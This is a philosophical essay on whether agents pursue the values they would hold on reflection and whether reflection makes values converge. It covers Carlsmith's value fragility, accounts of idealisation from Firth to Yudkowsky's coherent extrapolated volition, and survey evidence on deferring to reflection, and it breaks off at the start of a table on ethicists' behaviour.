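# Whether agents pursue the values they would hold on reflection, and whether reflection makes values converge or diverge

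## The claims to keep apart

An agent's values on reflection are the values it would endorse after learning more and thinking things through. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether agents act on such values and whether reflection would make different agents' values converge or diverge. These questions matter most for very powerful agents, because a difference in values too small to notice in daily life might still determine what such an agent did with a whole world.

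Two hypothetical people, Ruth and Omar, are both classical utilitarians. They think the best outcome is the one with the greatest total of happiness over suffering, no matter whose it is. They give to the same charities and keep their promises for the same reasons. They differ only about the best experience anyone could have, which Ruth thinks is a deep, still contentment and Omar thinks is something closer to exhilaration. In everyday life this difference doesn't affect what they do, because curing a toothache is good on either view. But if Omar gained sole control of the future, along with technology that could produce any experience in any quantity, would Ruth welcome the result?

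Ruth might find the future Omar makes nearly as good as the one she would have made herself, or she might see a universe full of the wrong thing. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes a similar case. Two people who have both arrived at classical utilitarianism still need to agree on which experiences are best, and on which brains or other physical structures produce them most efficiently, before they agree on what a mostly great future looks like. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), wonders whether such utilitarians would split into factions, one for "hedonium-1" and another for "hedonium-2" (hedonium is matter arranged to yield as much pleasure as possible). Whether Ruth has anything to fear depends on four questions that people often conflate: where Omar's thinking would finally take him, whether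 he would act on it, how hard he would push, and how much she would then lose from a small difference in their values.

### Three senses of "values"

Some of the confusion comes from the word "values", which can mean three things. An agent's stated values are what it says it cares about, sincerely or not. Its pursued values are the aims that best explain what it does when it has real choices. Its values on reflection are the consistent values it would endorse after some idealised process of learning and thinking.

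The values a person states, the values they pursue and the values they would hold on reflection can all differ. Daniel sincerely says that his family comes first and that he also cares about strangers in poverty. Yet he never gives to charity and spends his spare money on himself and on presents for his partner, so strangers have no place among the values he pursues. Suppose that after many years of honest thought he could no longer justify giving his partner's interests more weight than a stranger's. His values on reflection would then be impartial, unlike the values he states or pursues. Forethought makes a similar point with the example of someone who buys a birthday present despite strongly suspecting that long reflection would change how they spend the money.

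The phrase "some idealised process" leaves the process unspecified. An idealisation procedure is the particular process that is supposed to yield values on reflection, such as more facts, more time or better reasoning, and different procedures might give Daniel different answers. People can also reason differently within the same procedure. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, separates a person's starting values from the method used to extend them to unfamiliar cases. His example is the use of pigs in medical experiments, where existing moral practice may not fix a single correct verdict and people can refine the same concepts in different directions. So even if Ruth and Omar began with identical convictions, they could later disagree because Ruth drops an intuition when it clashes with a simple principle, while Omar drops the principle. Carlsmith adds that it is not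 always clear whether people differ in their starting values or in their method.

### Utility functions, maximising and moral facts

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Some sets of preferences have no utility function. If someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, the number for tea would have to be higher than itself. This is one reason the definition of values on reflection requires consistency.

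An agent that maximises a utility function picks the available outcome with the highest score, so its choice depends on which outcomes are available as well as on how it scores them. Suppose a town can fund a hospital, a meditation garden or a funfair. Ruth scores them 10, 5 and 3, and Omar scores them 10, 3 and 5. Both choose the hospital, so an observer who saw only this choice could not tell their values apart. Intense optimisation is a search through a very large space of possible futures for the one that scores highest on some set of values. In a space that large, the hospital may not be the best option for either of them.

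Agents can also use a value without maximising it. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith describes an honest person who uses honesty as a filter, making sure that an action is honest enough and then choosing on other grounds.

Another distinction concerns what reflection could discover. Moral realists hold that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them, and antirealists deny that there are such facts. In a Tanner Lecture on Human Values, the philosopher Barry Stroud described one kind of antirealist, the subjectivist. Subjectivists accept as a fact that people value some things above others, but deny that anyone can be correct or incorrect in doing so, as people can be about ordinary facts. (Forethought notes that academic philosophers often class subjectivism as a weak form of realism instead.) On the realist view, Ruth and Omar may be arguing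 about something that at least one of them has got wrong, whereas on the antirealist view they may both know everything there is to know and still disagree.

Readers who find the idea of a moral fact confused can instead ask a predictive question, as Forethought does. Would humans, aliens and AI systems that start from very different places arrive at the same ethical views under the right conditions, or would only beings that start close together do so? A person's answer need not follow from their view on whether moral facts exist. A realist may expect many people to miss or ignore the moral facts, and an antirealist may expect humans to agree in the end because they share a psychology.

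### Carlsmith's claims

The claim that small differences in values can be ruinous began as a claim about human values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that human value has several dimensions and that losing just one could make the future worthless. Without boredom, in one of his examples, the future might consist of "replaying a single highly optimized experience, over and over and over again". Carlsmith pointed out that a decent number of humans, including some of his friends, would accept a future like that. If they would still accept it on reflection, then from Yudkowsky's standpoint they are roughly like a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that cares only about how many paperclips exist. So the worry might also apply to differences between humans.

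Later in 2024 Carlsmith restated the idea for any two agents and split it into parts.

**Value fragility** concerns two agents, A and B, whose values still differ slightly after each has fully reflected. If someone optimises the future very intensely for A's values on reflection, then by default we should expect that future to be quite low in value by the standard of B's. If "slightly different" is a symmetric relation, the same claim holds with A and B swapped. A shorter version, which Carlsmith gave in 2025, compares a slightly wrong utility function with the true one, whereas the two-agent version doesn't require a true utility function.

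**Non-convergent reflection**, which Carlsmith calls "extremely non-convergent reflection", concerns an earlier stage. It is the claim that if A and B differ slightly in the parts of their psychology that bear on value, such as preferences, desires and ethical convictions, we should expect them to endorse at least somewhat different values on reflection. How much the remaining difference matters is a separate issue.

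**Real-world divergence** follows from the two claims together. It concerns two agents, A and B, whose psychologies differ slightly now, as almost any two people's do. If someone optimises the future very intensely for the values A would hold on reflection, B should expect by default to find that future quite low in value on reflection. Non-convergent reflection implies that the small difference today leads to a difference in final values, and value fragility implies that this difference is enough to make the future quite low in value for B.

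Both premises of this inference can hold by default, that is, more often than not, even if the conclusion does not. Suppose that 60 per cent of pairs with slightly different psychologies end up with different final values, and that 60 per cent of those pairs would find each other's ideal futures nearly worthless. Multiplying the two gives divergence for only 36 per cent of pairs.

Either premise can be true without the other. Suppose first that a very wide range of people, including Ruth and Omar, would all decide after enough thought that contentment is the best experience. Non-convergent reflection would then be false. Value fragility could still be true, because an agent with slightly different final values might make a future worthless to all of them. Ruth would have no reason to fear a reflective Omar, but she might have good reason to fear someone outside that range.

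Now imagine the reverse. Ruth and Omar think for as long as they like and still differ, but each has come to value both kinds of experience, with diminishing returns to each. Let *s* be the share of all resources that goes to exhilaration, and let *w* be the weight a person gives it. The value of a future is then

*w*√*s* + (1 − *w*)√(1 − *s*),

and an empty future is worth zero. Ruth's weight is 0.5 and Omar's is 0.6. Ruth's best future splits the resources equally, and Omar scores it at about 0.707. His own best future puts about 69 per cent into exhilaration and scores about 0.721. He therefore gets 98 per cent of what he could have had from a future that Ruth optimised as hard as possible with no thought for him. Their reflection has failed to converge, and value fragility is false of them. Had each of them thought that only the single best kind of experience counts, Ruth's ideal future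 would have been worth nothing to Omar. The size of the disagreement does not settle the matter, since the shape of the values counts too.

### From ideal futures to actual ones

Real-world divergence, despite its name, compares hypothetical futures. It is about how much Omar's ideal future would be worth to Ruth, and is no evidence that anyone will build that future. Carlsmith adds two empirical claims that would connect the comparison to what happens in reality.

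One claim is that sophisticated agents, given the time and resources to reflect, will end up optimising for something close to the values they would hold on reflection. The rough argument is that if those values set the standard for what an agent should do, then failing to pursue them is a mistake, and sophisticated agents avoid such mistakes. The example of Daniel and his birthday presents gives us reason to ask whether people see it that way.

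The other claim is that sophisticated agents with mature technology will optimise as intensely as value fragility requires. An agent could have definite values and the power to act on them without searching all possible futures for the best one. Carlsmith means the claim to cover both humans with superintelligent AI at their disposal and AI systems acting for themselves.

A worry close to value fragility can remain even if agents never act on the values they would hold on reflection. Suppose an AI system fills the world with paperclips, although on reflection it would have preferred staples. It has made a mistake by its own standards, but the paperclips are no better for anyone else. Carlsmith therefore offers a version of value fragility that leaves out reflection: when two value systems differ at least slightly, a future that someone optimises intensely for one will be quite low in value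 according to the other. But unreflective values may contradict each other, like the preferences about tea, coffee and juice, and then it is unclear what optimising for them would mean.

The table sets out the claims in their original form.

| Claim | Starts from | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Non-convergent reflection | Two agents with slightly different psychologies | At least somewhat different values on reflection |
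| Value fragility | Slightly different values on reflection, and intense optimisation for one agent's | A future worth little by the other agent's values on reflection |
| Real-world divergence (follows from the two claims above) | Slightly different psychologies, and intense optimisation for one agent's values on reflection | A future worth little by the other agent's values on reflection |
| Optimisation for values on reflection | A sophisticated agent with time and resources to reflect | Conduct that aims at roughly its values on reflection |
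| Real-world intense optimisation | A sophisticated agent with mature technology | Optimisation as intense as value fragility presupposes |

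## What it means to hold a value on reflection

What Ruth would value on reflection depends on the idealisation procedure. Philosophers have proposed many, some to define what is morally right, others to define what is good for a particular person, and one as an instruction for a superintelligent AI. The procedures differ in whose attitudes count and in what has to change in a person before those attitudes count.

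### The main accounts

In 1952 Roderick Firth developed a modern version of an idea that David Hume and Adam Smith had held in some form, that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can picture all of them vividly, has no stake in the outcome, stays calm, is consistent and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth left out moral facts because it would be circular to define "right" as what someone who knows what is right would approve of. On this account the same observer sets the standard for everyone, so no one has a separate set of ideal values. But two observers who fit this description might still disagree, since normal human beings differ.

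Richard Brandt began instead with an individual's desires. He tested them by a process he called cognitive psychotherapy, which Sennett describes in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible, with no pressure from authority, no reward or punishment and no evaluative language. Brandt counts a desire as irrational if it would fade under this treatment, and as rational otherwise. Someone who longs for fame, for example, might stop longing for it after repeatedly picturing how famous people spend their days. Brandt admitted that some desires may resist the treatment because people learned them so firmly when they were young, and these count as rational too. Sennett objects that they would include the cravings of a compulsive eater who knows exactly what his eating is doing to him.

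That man probably wishes he didn't want the food. Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, defines value in terms of this kind of wish. To value something is to desire to desire it, and a thing is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. The ideal condition is full imaginative acquaintance, which means a complete and accurate sense of what it would be like for the thing to be real. Lewis saw that his definition raises the question of who "we" are. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, describes the possibility that people's dispositions may not converge as a recurring problem for such theories.

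*Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes Peter Railton's account of what is non-morally good for a person. Railton imagines A+, a version of an actual person, A, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and never errs in choosing means to his ends. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's position. Railton appeals to what A+ would want for A because what A+ wants for himself can be a poor guide to A's good. For example, A might need a doctor's opinion, but A+ has no use for one because he already knows everything. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) retells Railton's own example, in which Lonnie feels ill and wants milk. The idealised Lonnie knows that clear liquids would help and milk would not, so he would want Lonnie to want clear liquids.

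Michael Smith's test is what a person would desire if they were fully rational, with no false beliefs, all the relevant true ones and no errors in deliberation. Smith (1989) presented his theory of rightness as compatible with Lewis's theory of value. He later said that good deliberation includes fitting one's desires into a coherent whole, so a rational person might gain or lose basic desires by deliberating. Smith expects all rational agents to arrive at the same basic desires.

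Reflective equilibrium works on judgements rather than desires. Nelson Goodman described the method for logic, where people amend a rule if it leads to conclusions they can't accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they won't give up. John Rawls named the method and applied it to justice. A person begins with general principles and confident judgements about particular cases, and adjusts either until they fit together. If Ruth believes that people must always keep their promises, but also that she should miss a lunch date to help someone who has collapsed in the street, she has to revise one of these beliefs. In the "wide" version, her principles must also fit her scientific and philosophical beliefs.

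*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) combines several of these ideas in a proposal for what a superintelligent AI should aim at. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense, Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what a person wants in this sense their volition. The AI would work out the volition of humanity, meaning what people would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured together.

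The clause about the people we wish we were can overturn a firm decision. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve because he hates him, but says he is doing it to protect others. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to be free of his hatred one day. If he would look back on the plan with horror once his hatred had faded, Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition. Fred's desire might still pass Brandt's test, because there may be no fact about Steve that would weaken it.

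Yudkowsky expected some volitions to be hard to extrapolate, and he named three problems. What Fred would want might be unpredictable (spread), self-contradictory (muddle), or so far from his present views that nobody could explain it to him (distance). In a case of muddle, Fred would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should act only where many people's volitions agree strongly, and that it should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand, the AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists. If human volition proved too chaotic to extrapolate at all, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

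### One person, two procedures

Daniel, who says he cares about strangers but gives them nothing, would end up with different values under two of these procedures. He loves his partner and believes he ought to put his partner first. He also believes equal suffering calls for equal concern, and he can't name anything that makes his partner's suffering worse than anyone else's.

Under Brandt's procedure, Daniel repeatedly pictures a child with malaria, the price of treatment, and how quickly his partner forgot the last present. His indifference to strangers fades, because it came partly from never picturing them. His taste for giving expensive presents fades too. His love for his partner stays, because it never rested on a factual mistake. The procedure also tests desires against logic, but loving one person more than another isn't contradictory. Daniel ends up wanting to help strangers, but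 wanting to help his partner more.

Under reflective equilibrium, Daniel has the same facts, but he must also resolve a conflict between his belief that equal suffering calls for equal concern and his belief that it is right to put his partner first. He spends years looking for an exception to the principle that isn't arbitrary and doesn't find one. Because he is surer of the principle, he gives up the belief about his partner. He may love his partner as much as ever, but he no longer endorses acting on that love when a stranger needs the money more.

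Now suppose Daniel has £10,000. He could pay for an operation to save the sight in one of his partner's eyes, or he could prevent several strangers from going blind. He pays for the operation after Brandt's procedure, and helps the strangers after reaching reflective equilibrium. He hasn't got a fact wrong in either case. But if he had been surer that his partner comes first than he was of the principle, reflective equilibrium might have led him to keep that belief and add an exception to the principle.

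### Could one self compare every life?

Many of these accounts need a judge who knows what all the options are like. Velleman, in *Brandt's Definition of Good* (1988), Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Connie Rosati and Don Loeb all doubted that such a judge could exist. Sobel's example is a first kiss. To compare all the first kisses you might have had, you would have to experience each as someone who had never kissed anyone, and you could only do that once.

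Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* describes the possibilities that Sobel considered. If the judge learns about a life without living it, they may miss something that only living it would reveal. If they live many lives in a row, they bring to each one memories that the real person would lack. If they forget each life before starting the next, their verdicts from within different lives might conflict.

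Rosati argued that information is not enough either. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, gives the example of choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute insensitivity. Only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate each life. Someone who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they had no character of their own on which to base a preference. Ruth and Omar would face this difficulty if they asked a judge to settle their dispute, because the judge would have to know the deepest contentment as it feels to someone like Ruth and the highest exhilaration as it feels to someone like Omar, and then prefer one feeling to the other.

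Rosati also asked why an actual person should care what their fully informed self wants. As Norlin puts it, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want it. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to Rosati that people's ideals about what kind of person to be are already part of their motivations. If so, a fully informed self who lived up to Ruth's ideals would be less alien to her than the imaginary chocolate lover is to someone who hates chocolate.

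Another reply is that the judge doesn't have to know everything or be free of error. Norlin points out that the objections apply only to accounts that require all the information there is. Someone could instead define Ruth's good as what she would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing. Gwern notes that Sobel's argument assumes a judge who never makes a mistake, and that it fails if the judge is allowed some errors. People already make rough comparisons between lives when they choose a career or decide whether to have children.

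These replies are good enough for most practical choices, but they are less helpful for deciding whether Ruth and Omar would agree in the end. If the judge has limited knowledge, the answer may depend on which facts the judge doesn't know. And if some well-informed versions of Ruth would prefer one life while others would prefer another, there may be no fact about which life is better for her.

### Why would a subjectivist idealise?

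David Enoch granted, for the sake of argument, that idealised desires give the right answers about what is valuable, but asked what reason a subjectivist could have for using them. Sobel (2009) sets out Enoch's argument and replies to it in *Subjectivism and Idealization*.

Enoch compares a person's desires to a watch. It makes sense to check the battery before trusting the watch, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a watch with a dying battery would be as correct as any other. Subjectivists think that a person's desires make things valuable for that person, so it is unclear why the desires would need improving first. Improving them would make sense if they were a way of detecting independent values, but subjectivists deny that there are such values.

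One argument for basing value on idealised desires is that they give sensible results where actual desires give absurd ones. Enoch thinks this is ad hoc, because a theory needs more support than giving the verdicts its author wanted. Lewis suggested another argument, that people already do something like idealising when they try to imagine an option fully before deciding whether it would be good for them. Enoch replies that they do so because they are implicitly realists, who think there is something to find out. He accepts that subjectivists could avoid his objection by saying openly that they are revising the ordinary idea of value rather than describing it. Sobel observes that Brandt, Lewis and Railton all presented their theories in that spirit.

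Sobel also offers a reason for idealising that Enoch had not considered. If someone wants a thing only because they have a false picture of it, in a sense they don't want the thing as it really is. Sobel compares idealisation to a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The testers clean the taster's palate between samples, vary the order and make sure the taster is equally hungry each time. They don't need to know the taster's favourite in advance, because they are only trying to give the taster an accurate impression of each flavour. Similarly, a subjectivist can improve people's knowledge of their options without assuming that any option is better than another. Enoch rejected this argument in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

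Sobel's reason seems a good reason to give people accurate knowledge of their options. It less clearly supports the other improvements, such as calm, impartiality, coherence or becoming the person one wishes to be. Daniel, for example, was not correcting a mistake about what anything would be like when he gave up the belief that his partner comes first. Sobel's two papers are also in tension. In 2009 he says that an idealisation loses this justification to the extent that it can't provide a perfect forecast of each option, but in 1994 he had argued that full information accounts can't provide one. He accepts that serious objections of this kind remain.

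### Who chooses the procedure?

Carlsmith has described idealising subjectivism as something like his best guess about the nature of value, but he doubts that it can give people an authoritative standard. One of his worries is how to tell reflection from brainwashing. An altruist might learn that reading a certain novel would turn her into an egoist, although it contains no falsehoods or errors in logic. Should her ideal reflection include reading it? Before reading it she would say that it would corrupt her, and afterwards she would say that it had opened her eyes. A realist can say that one of these judgements is closer to the truth about value, but a subjectivist can't, because ideal reflection has to determine what is valuable for the altruist.

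Knowing all the facts may not settle what someone would value on reflection. A being that knew every fact would need a mind far larger than a human one. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of light bouncing around tiny machines. This being can't explain the appeal, except to say that it is a bit like happiness, and it thinks the result is probably not conscious. Knowing more facts doesn't obviously help us decide whether it has understood something important or lost touch with everything Carlsmith cares about. Facts also can't establish how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong intuition, or why a calm hour should count for more than a passionate one.

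Perhaps the right procedure for Ruth is the one she favours now, but she may be as torn about procedures as she is about everything else. She might also be wrong about them, and if her present preference decides which procedure is right, nothing could show that she was wrong. Some people would prefer to settle their beliefs early and never look at them again, and on this view they would have reflected ideally despite hardly reflecting at all.

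Ruth could also ask which procedure she would favour on reflection, but this is circular, because the answer depends on which kind of reflection she means. She might look for a procedure that she would endorse after going through it, but too many procedures would pass that test. If someone brainwashed her into caring only about paperclips, she would approve of the brainwashing, because it led her to care about them.

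So the choice of a procedure already expresses some values. Someone who adds empathy to the list of ideal traits has decided that responding to other people's feelings makes a person's values better. Some procedures can still be better than others. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his idealised selves would devote themselves to eating as many bricks as they could, and he says it may be right to trust a range of such selves over his present one even if they disagree with each other. Many useful concepts are vague, and "what I would value on reflection" may be one of them. But where the idealised selves disagree, Carlsmith thinks a person has to choose which to listen to, and in doing so partly creates their values rather than discovering them.

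### One end point, several or none

The procedures that a reasonable person might accept, including different orders of meeting the same facts and arguments, might all lead Ruth to the same values, to different values, or to no final values at all. Carlsmith's arguments suggest that a person may have several possible sets of final values, unless the procedures happen to agree. Sobel's and Rosati's arguments suggest that procedures requiring full information may lead to no final values, because nobody could complete them. Ruth might also never settle on final values if she kept dropping a principle because of a counterexample and then taking it back because she couldn't do without it.

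If Ruth and Omar have one end point each, then the sentence "Ruth and Omar would agree on reflection" is simply true or false.

If they have several end points, the sentence could mean at least three things. It could mean that at least one procedure would bring them to the same values, which might be true of people who have very little in common. It could mean that they would agree whenever they went through the same procedure, even if one procedure led them both to contentment and another led them both to exhilaration. Or it could mean that they would agree whatever procedure each of them went through. This last reading is so strict that even two exact copies of Ruth might not meet it. If she has two end points, the copies could reflect separately and end up disagreeing.

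Some made-up numbers show why this matters. Suppose that the order in which Ruth meets the arguments affects her conclusion, as experiments on order effects give some reason to expect. She has a 70 per cent chance of settling on contentment and a 30 per cent chance of settling on exhilaration, while Omar's chances are 40 and 60 per cent. If they reflect independently, the probability that they agree is

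0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46.

For two copies of Ruth, the probability is

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

So Ruth and Omar disagree 54 per cent of the time, but two copies of Ruth disagree 42 per cent. Most of the disagreement would occur even between people who started out identical. To find out whether a small difference in starting values drives people apart, we would therefore need to compare how often they disagree after reflecting with how often each would disagree with a copy of themselves.

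If either Ruth's or Omar's reflection has no end point, there are no final values to compare, and the sentence is false or has no clear meaning. They could still agree about some things. Ruth might never decide which experience is best, but she might reject a future full of agony at every stage. If Omar also rejected it at every stage, they would have a stable agreement about what to avoid. Yudkowsky's AI could act on an agreement like that, since it needs less consensus to prevent a future than to bring one about.

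## Whether agents act on the values they would hold on reflection

Even if Omar has definite values on reflection, Ruth can use them to predict what he will do only if he acts on them. Carlsmith gives the following rough argument that sophisticated agents will act on such values.

1. An agent's values on reflection are the standard for what it should do by its own lights.
2. An agent that fails to act on them is therefore making a mistake by its own lights.
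3. Sophisticated agents with enough time and resources avoid mistakes of this kind.
4. So sophisticated agents with enough time and resources will act on something close to their values on reflection.

The argument depends on what "mistake" means. Intelligence mainly helps people avoid the mistakes they care about. Travellers want to avoid taking the wrong train, so better informed ones do it less often. Leaving the commas out of a shopping list is a mistake by the standards of written English, but even a brilliant novelist might not bother to put them in. The argument therefore also has to assume that agents care about living up to the values they would hold on reflection.

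### Wanting what is best, whatever it is

Forethought uses the philosophical terms *de re* and *de dicto* to distinguish two ways of wanting to do good. Suppose Alice wants to help the poor and believes that this is the best thing to do. If she would keep helping the poor even after learning that something else was better, her motivation is *de re*, meaning that she wants to help the poor in particular. If she would switch, her motivation is at least partly *de dicto*, meaning that she wants to do whatever is best. She then also has a reason to find out what is best.

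The argument works for the version of Alice who would switch. It works less well for Daniel, who buys his partner a birthday present while suspecting that years of honest thought would leave him unable to justify it. He wants to please his partner whether or not a more reflective Daniel would approve. He may react to learning that reflection would change his mind much as he would to learning that a blow to the head would change it.

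Carlsmith describes a friend who was distressed that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend could simply reject that self. What someone would value under certain conditions is one more fact about them, and they still have to decide what to do about it.

A defender of the argument can reply that *de re* desires may also rest on mistakes. If Daniel learned that the surgeon who offered to save his partner's sight was a fraud, he would keep his £10,000, even if he had never wanted to do what is best as such. Almost everyone has a reason to want reflection to correct their beliefs about how to get what they want. But this reply doesn't cover the reflection that led Daniel to give up his belief that his partner comes first, because that belief didn't rest on a factual error.

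Other people are willing to reflect only if some favoured belief is not open to question. Forethought's examples include environmentalism, particular religious views and an overriding concern for biological humans. Politicians already pick advisers who broadly share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is wrong. Similarly, a committed environmentalist might ask a superintelligent AI how to protect wilderness, but not whether wilderness matters. Her caution may be reasonable, because open-ended reflection might make her lose something she thinks is worth fighting for, while someone with no settled views has little to lose.

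The defender could let each agent choose their own idealisation procedure. The environmentalist's values on reflection would then be the ones she would reach while holding her commitment to wilderness fixed, and she would probably act on those. This saves the premise that values on reflection set the standard, but it weakens the conclusion, because the more beliefs agents may protect, the closer their values on reflection will be to the values they already have. If Omar protects his belief that exhilaration is the best experience, he will not come to share Ruth's view, however long he reflects.

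### Would people defer to reflection?

Forethought suspects that most people today would find the idea of reflecting on what is good confusing, expect their views to survive it, or see their reflective self as undesirably alien. A 2022 survey gives some support to the guess that people expect their views to survive reflection, but it also suggests that they respect reflection more than Forethought supposes.

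Hobbhahn and Landgrebe asked about 1,000 US workers, recruited online, eight contentious moral questions. Around 20 per cent strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral and around 45 per cent strongly disagreed. Most of those who didn't think early abortion immoral said they would keep this view even if strong scientific evidence showed that the fetus was conscious. More than 80 per cent of respondents thought it somewhat or very unlikely that they would change their minds on such questions in the next ten years.

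The same people were much more flexible about procedures. They rated seven ways of arriving at a good social policy: democracy, a team of world-class experts, debate between experts who disagree, thinking about the issue for a very long time, maximising happiness, finding what most people consent to, and finding what one's friends and family agree with. On average they approved of all seven, and approved more when they imagined a future society of very intelligent, educated and well-meaning people. When told that this society had reached the opposite of their own view on abortion, they approved less, but on average still leaned towards agreement for every method except asking friends and family.

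*Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, a paper on this survey and its follow-up, treats the result as evidence that people may support giving AI systems a reflection procedure to follow instead of particular moral beliefs. But respondents may have approved partly because they expected the methods to favor their own views. Most thought each method would produce results a bit more like their own view, and those who expected this more strongly tended to approve more, although the correlations were all below 0.5. Survey respondents also tend to agree with statements regardless of content, which may have raised approval.

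In their follow-up, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe found that rewording the questions made little difference. Approval fell when they told respondents that the decision makers did not share their moral or political views, or reminded them that decision makers have flaws. It fell much further when benevolent AIs replaced the benevolent humans, although the descriptions were otherwise almost the same. According to *Aligned with who?*, which discusses a third survey of 1,000 Americans, the researchers still thought respondents might be open to AI systems that follow procedures for arriving at better values.

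All these questions were about social policy, and people can accept a policy without adopting the values behind it. Someone who loses a referendum, for example, can obey the new law and still think the other side was wrong. The surveys therefore show some willingness to let a fair process settle public disputes, but not that Daniel would let his reflective self decide how he spends his own money.

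### Reasons an agent might hold back

An agent might agree that reflection would show it what is best and still prefer its own interests. If Ruth and Omar each wanted only a good life for themselves, they wouldn't care that their AI advisers agreed about what would be good for everyone. They could still be acting on the values they would hold on reflection, since those values may be selfish too. Someone who thinks hard about how to get the best life for himself, and then pursues it, is doing what Carlsmith's argument predicts. The difficult case is a person who is selfish now but would be impartial on reflection.

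Wealth might narrow the gap for people who already care a little about others, because most selfish desires become less pressing as people satisfy them. Suppose that Omar spends *x* million pounds on himself and gives away *y* million, and that he judges the result by

ln *x* + 0.001*y*.

The first few million he spends on himself matter far more to him than the same amount given away. But once he has spent £1 billion on himself, he values spending another pound on himself no more than giving it away, so he gives away everything above that. With £500 million he would give nothing, and with £10 billion he would give 90 per cent. A weak concern for others could thus determine what happens to most of a very large fortune.

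Forethought accepts this reasoning up to a point, but notes that billionaires have so far behaved differently. Their combined wealth is about $16 trillion. If it earns 5 per cent a year, their income is $800 billion, and they give away around $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that income. Some selfish desires may also never be satisfied. A person could want to collect as many galaxies as possible, or to have grander monuments than a rival. Even someone who gives away most of their fortune might give it to a cause they would reject on reflection.

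People can also avoid finding out what they would value on reflection. Forethought considers what would happen if there were moral facts to discover. Internalists think that anyone who sincerely believes an act is wrong is to some degree motivated to avoid it. If they are right, people who don't want their motives to change have a reason not to learn the facts, which may be why some people dislike lectures about how much they should give to charity. Externalists think that someone can believe an act is wrong without being any less inclined to do it. If they are right, people might learn the facts and carry on as before, like those who agree that they ought to give but never do.

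One reply is that several accounts of values on reflection already include motivation. If Daniel would feel no pull towards helping strangers even after full reflection, then on accounts like Brandt's or Lewis's, helping them isn't one of his values on reflection, so he isn't ignoring any of those values by not helping. This answers the externalist's case but not the case of the person who avoids reflecting, since he would be moved if he let himself think about the question. His avoidance may be hard to keep up if advice is easy to get and everyone around him is taking it. But some people gain standing in their group by refusing to listen to critics, and making advice easier to get wouldn't change that.

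Even someone who is willing to listen might not be persuaded. Forethought gives the example of explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. The priest might come to agree if he had centuries to learn about computers and the societies that use them, but he won't agree in an afternoon. Similarly, an argument that would convince Ruth after a million years of thought with a much larger mind may not convince her today.

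Carlsmith's argument, however, allows agents enough time. Forethought expects that with superintelligent AI each person could run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting up to millions of years. Ruth could then approach the final conclusion in small steps, checking each before taking the next. But she might approve of every step as she took it and still end up with values that would horrify her today. She could also defer to her reflective self without following its reasoning, as patients defer to doctors. Patients, though, usually agree with their doctors about what health is and can see whether the treatment works. Ruth would be deferring about the goal itself, and she would have no similar way to check the result.

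### Transformative experience

Reflection might also change Ruth in ways that she can't assess in advance. The philosopher L. A. Paul discussed such changes in a 2014 book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, a transformative experience teaches a person what the experience is like, which they couldn't have learned without having it, and also changes things such as their core preferences and life goals. Falling in love for the first time can do both. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* compares tasting durian, a strong-smelling fruit, with becoming a parent. People who haven't tasted durian don't know what it is like or how much they would value it. Becoming a parent also changes what people care about most, and other parents can't tell them what it will be like to be themselves afterwards.

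Long reflection could have both effects on Ruth. She might have experiences that she can't yet imagine and come back with different priorities. She can't tell beforehand what it would be like to be that person, so she might reasonably choose not to start. If so, a sophisticated agent could stay as it is without making any mistake it could recognise.

But people often choose to have children. Ruth might likewise start reflecting out of curiosity about who she would become. She might also change without deciding to. Carel and Kidd (2019) argue in *Expanding transformative experience* that many transformative experiences happen gradually, and a person who reads a little philosophy every year may end up with new values without facing a momentous choice.

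Ruth could also let a simulated copy of herself reflect first. The copy could tell her which future it now preferred, but not what it was like to be the copy. She would still have to decide how much its opinion should count. So transformative experience gives agents a reason to hesitate before reflecting, but we can't confidently predict from it that they will refuse.

### What happens when people study ethics

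Professional ethicists have spent years examining moral questions, so their conduct is some evidence of whether careful thought changes what people do. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust 2014) compared the attitudes and conduct of 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust 2014) combined these results with those of the pair's other studies, including ones in which they observed conference audiences and sent professors emails that seemed to come from students. The table gives some of the results.

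| Measure | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
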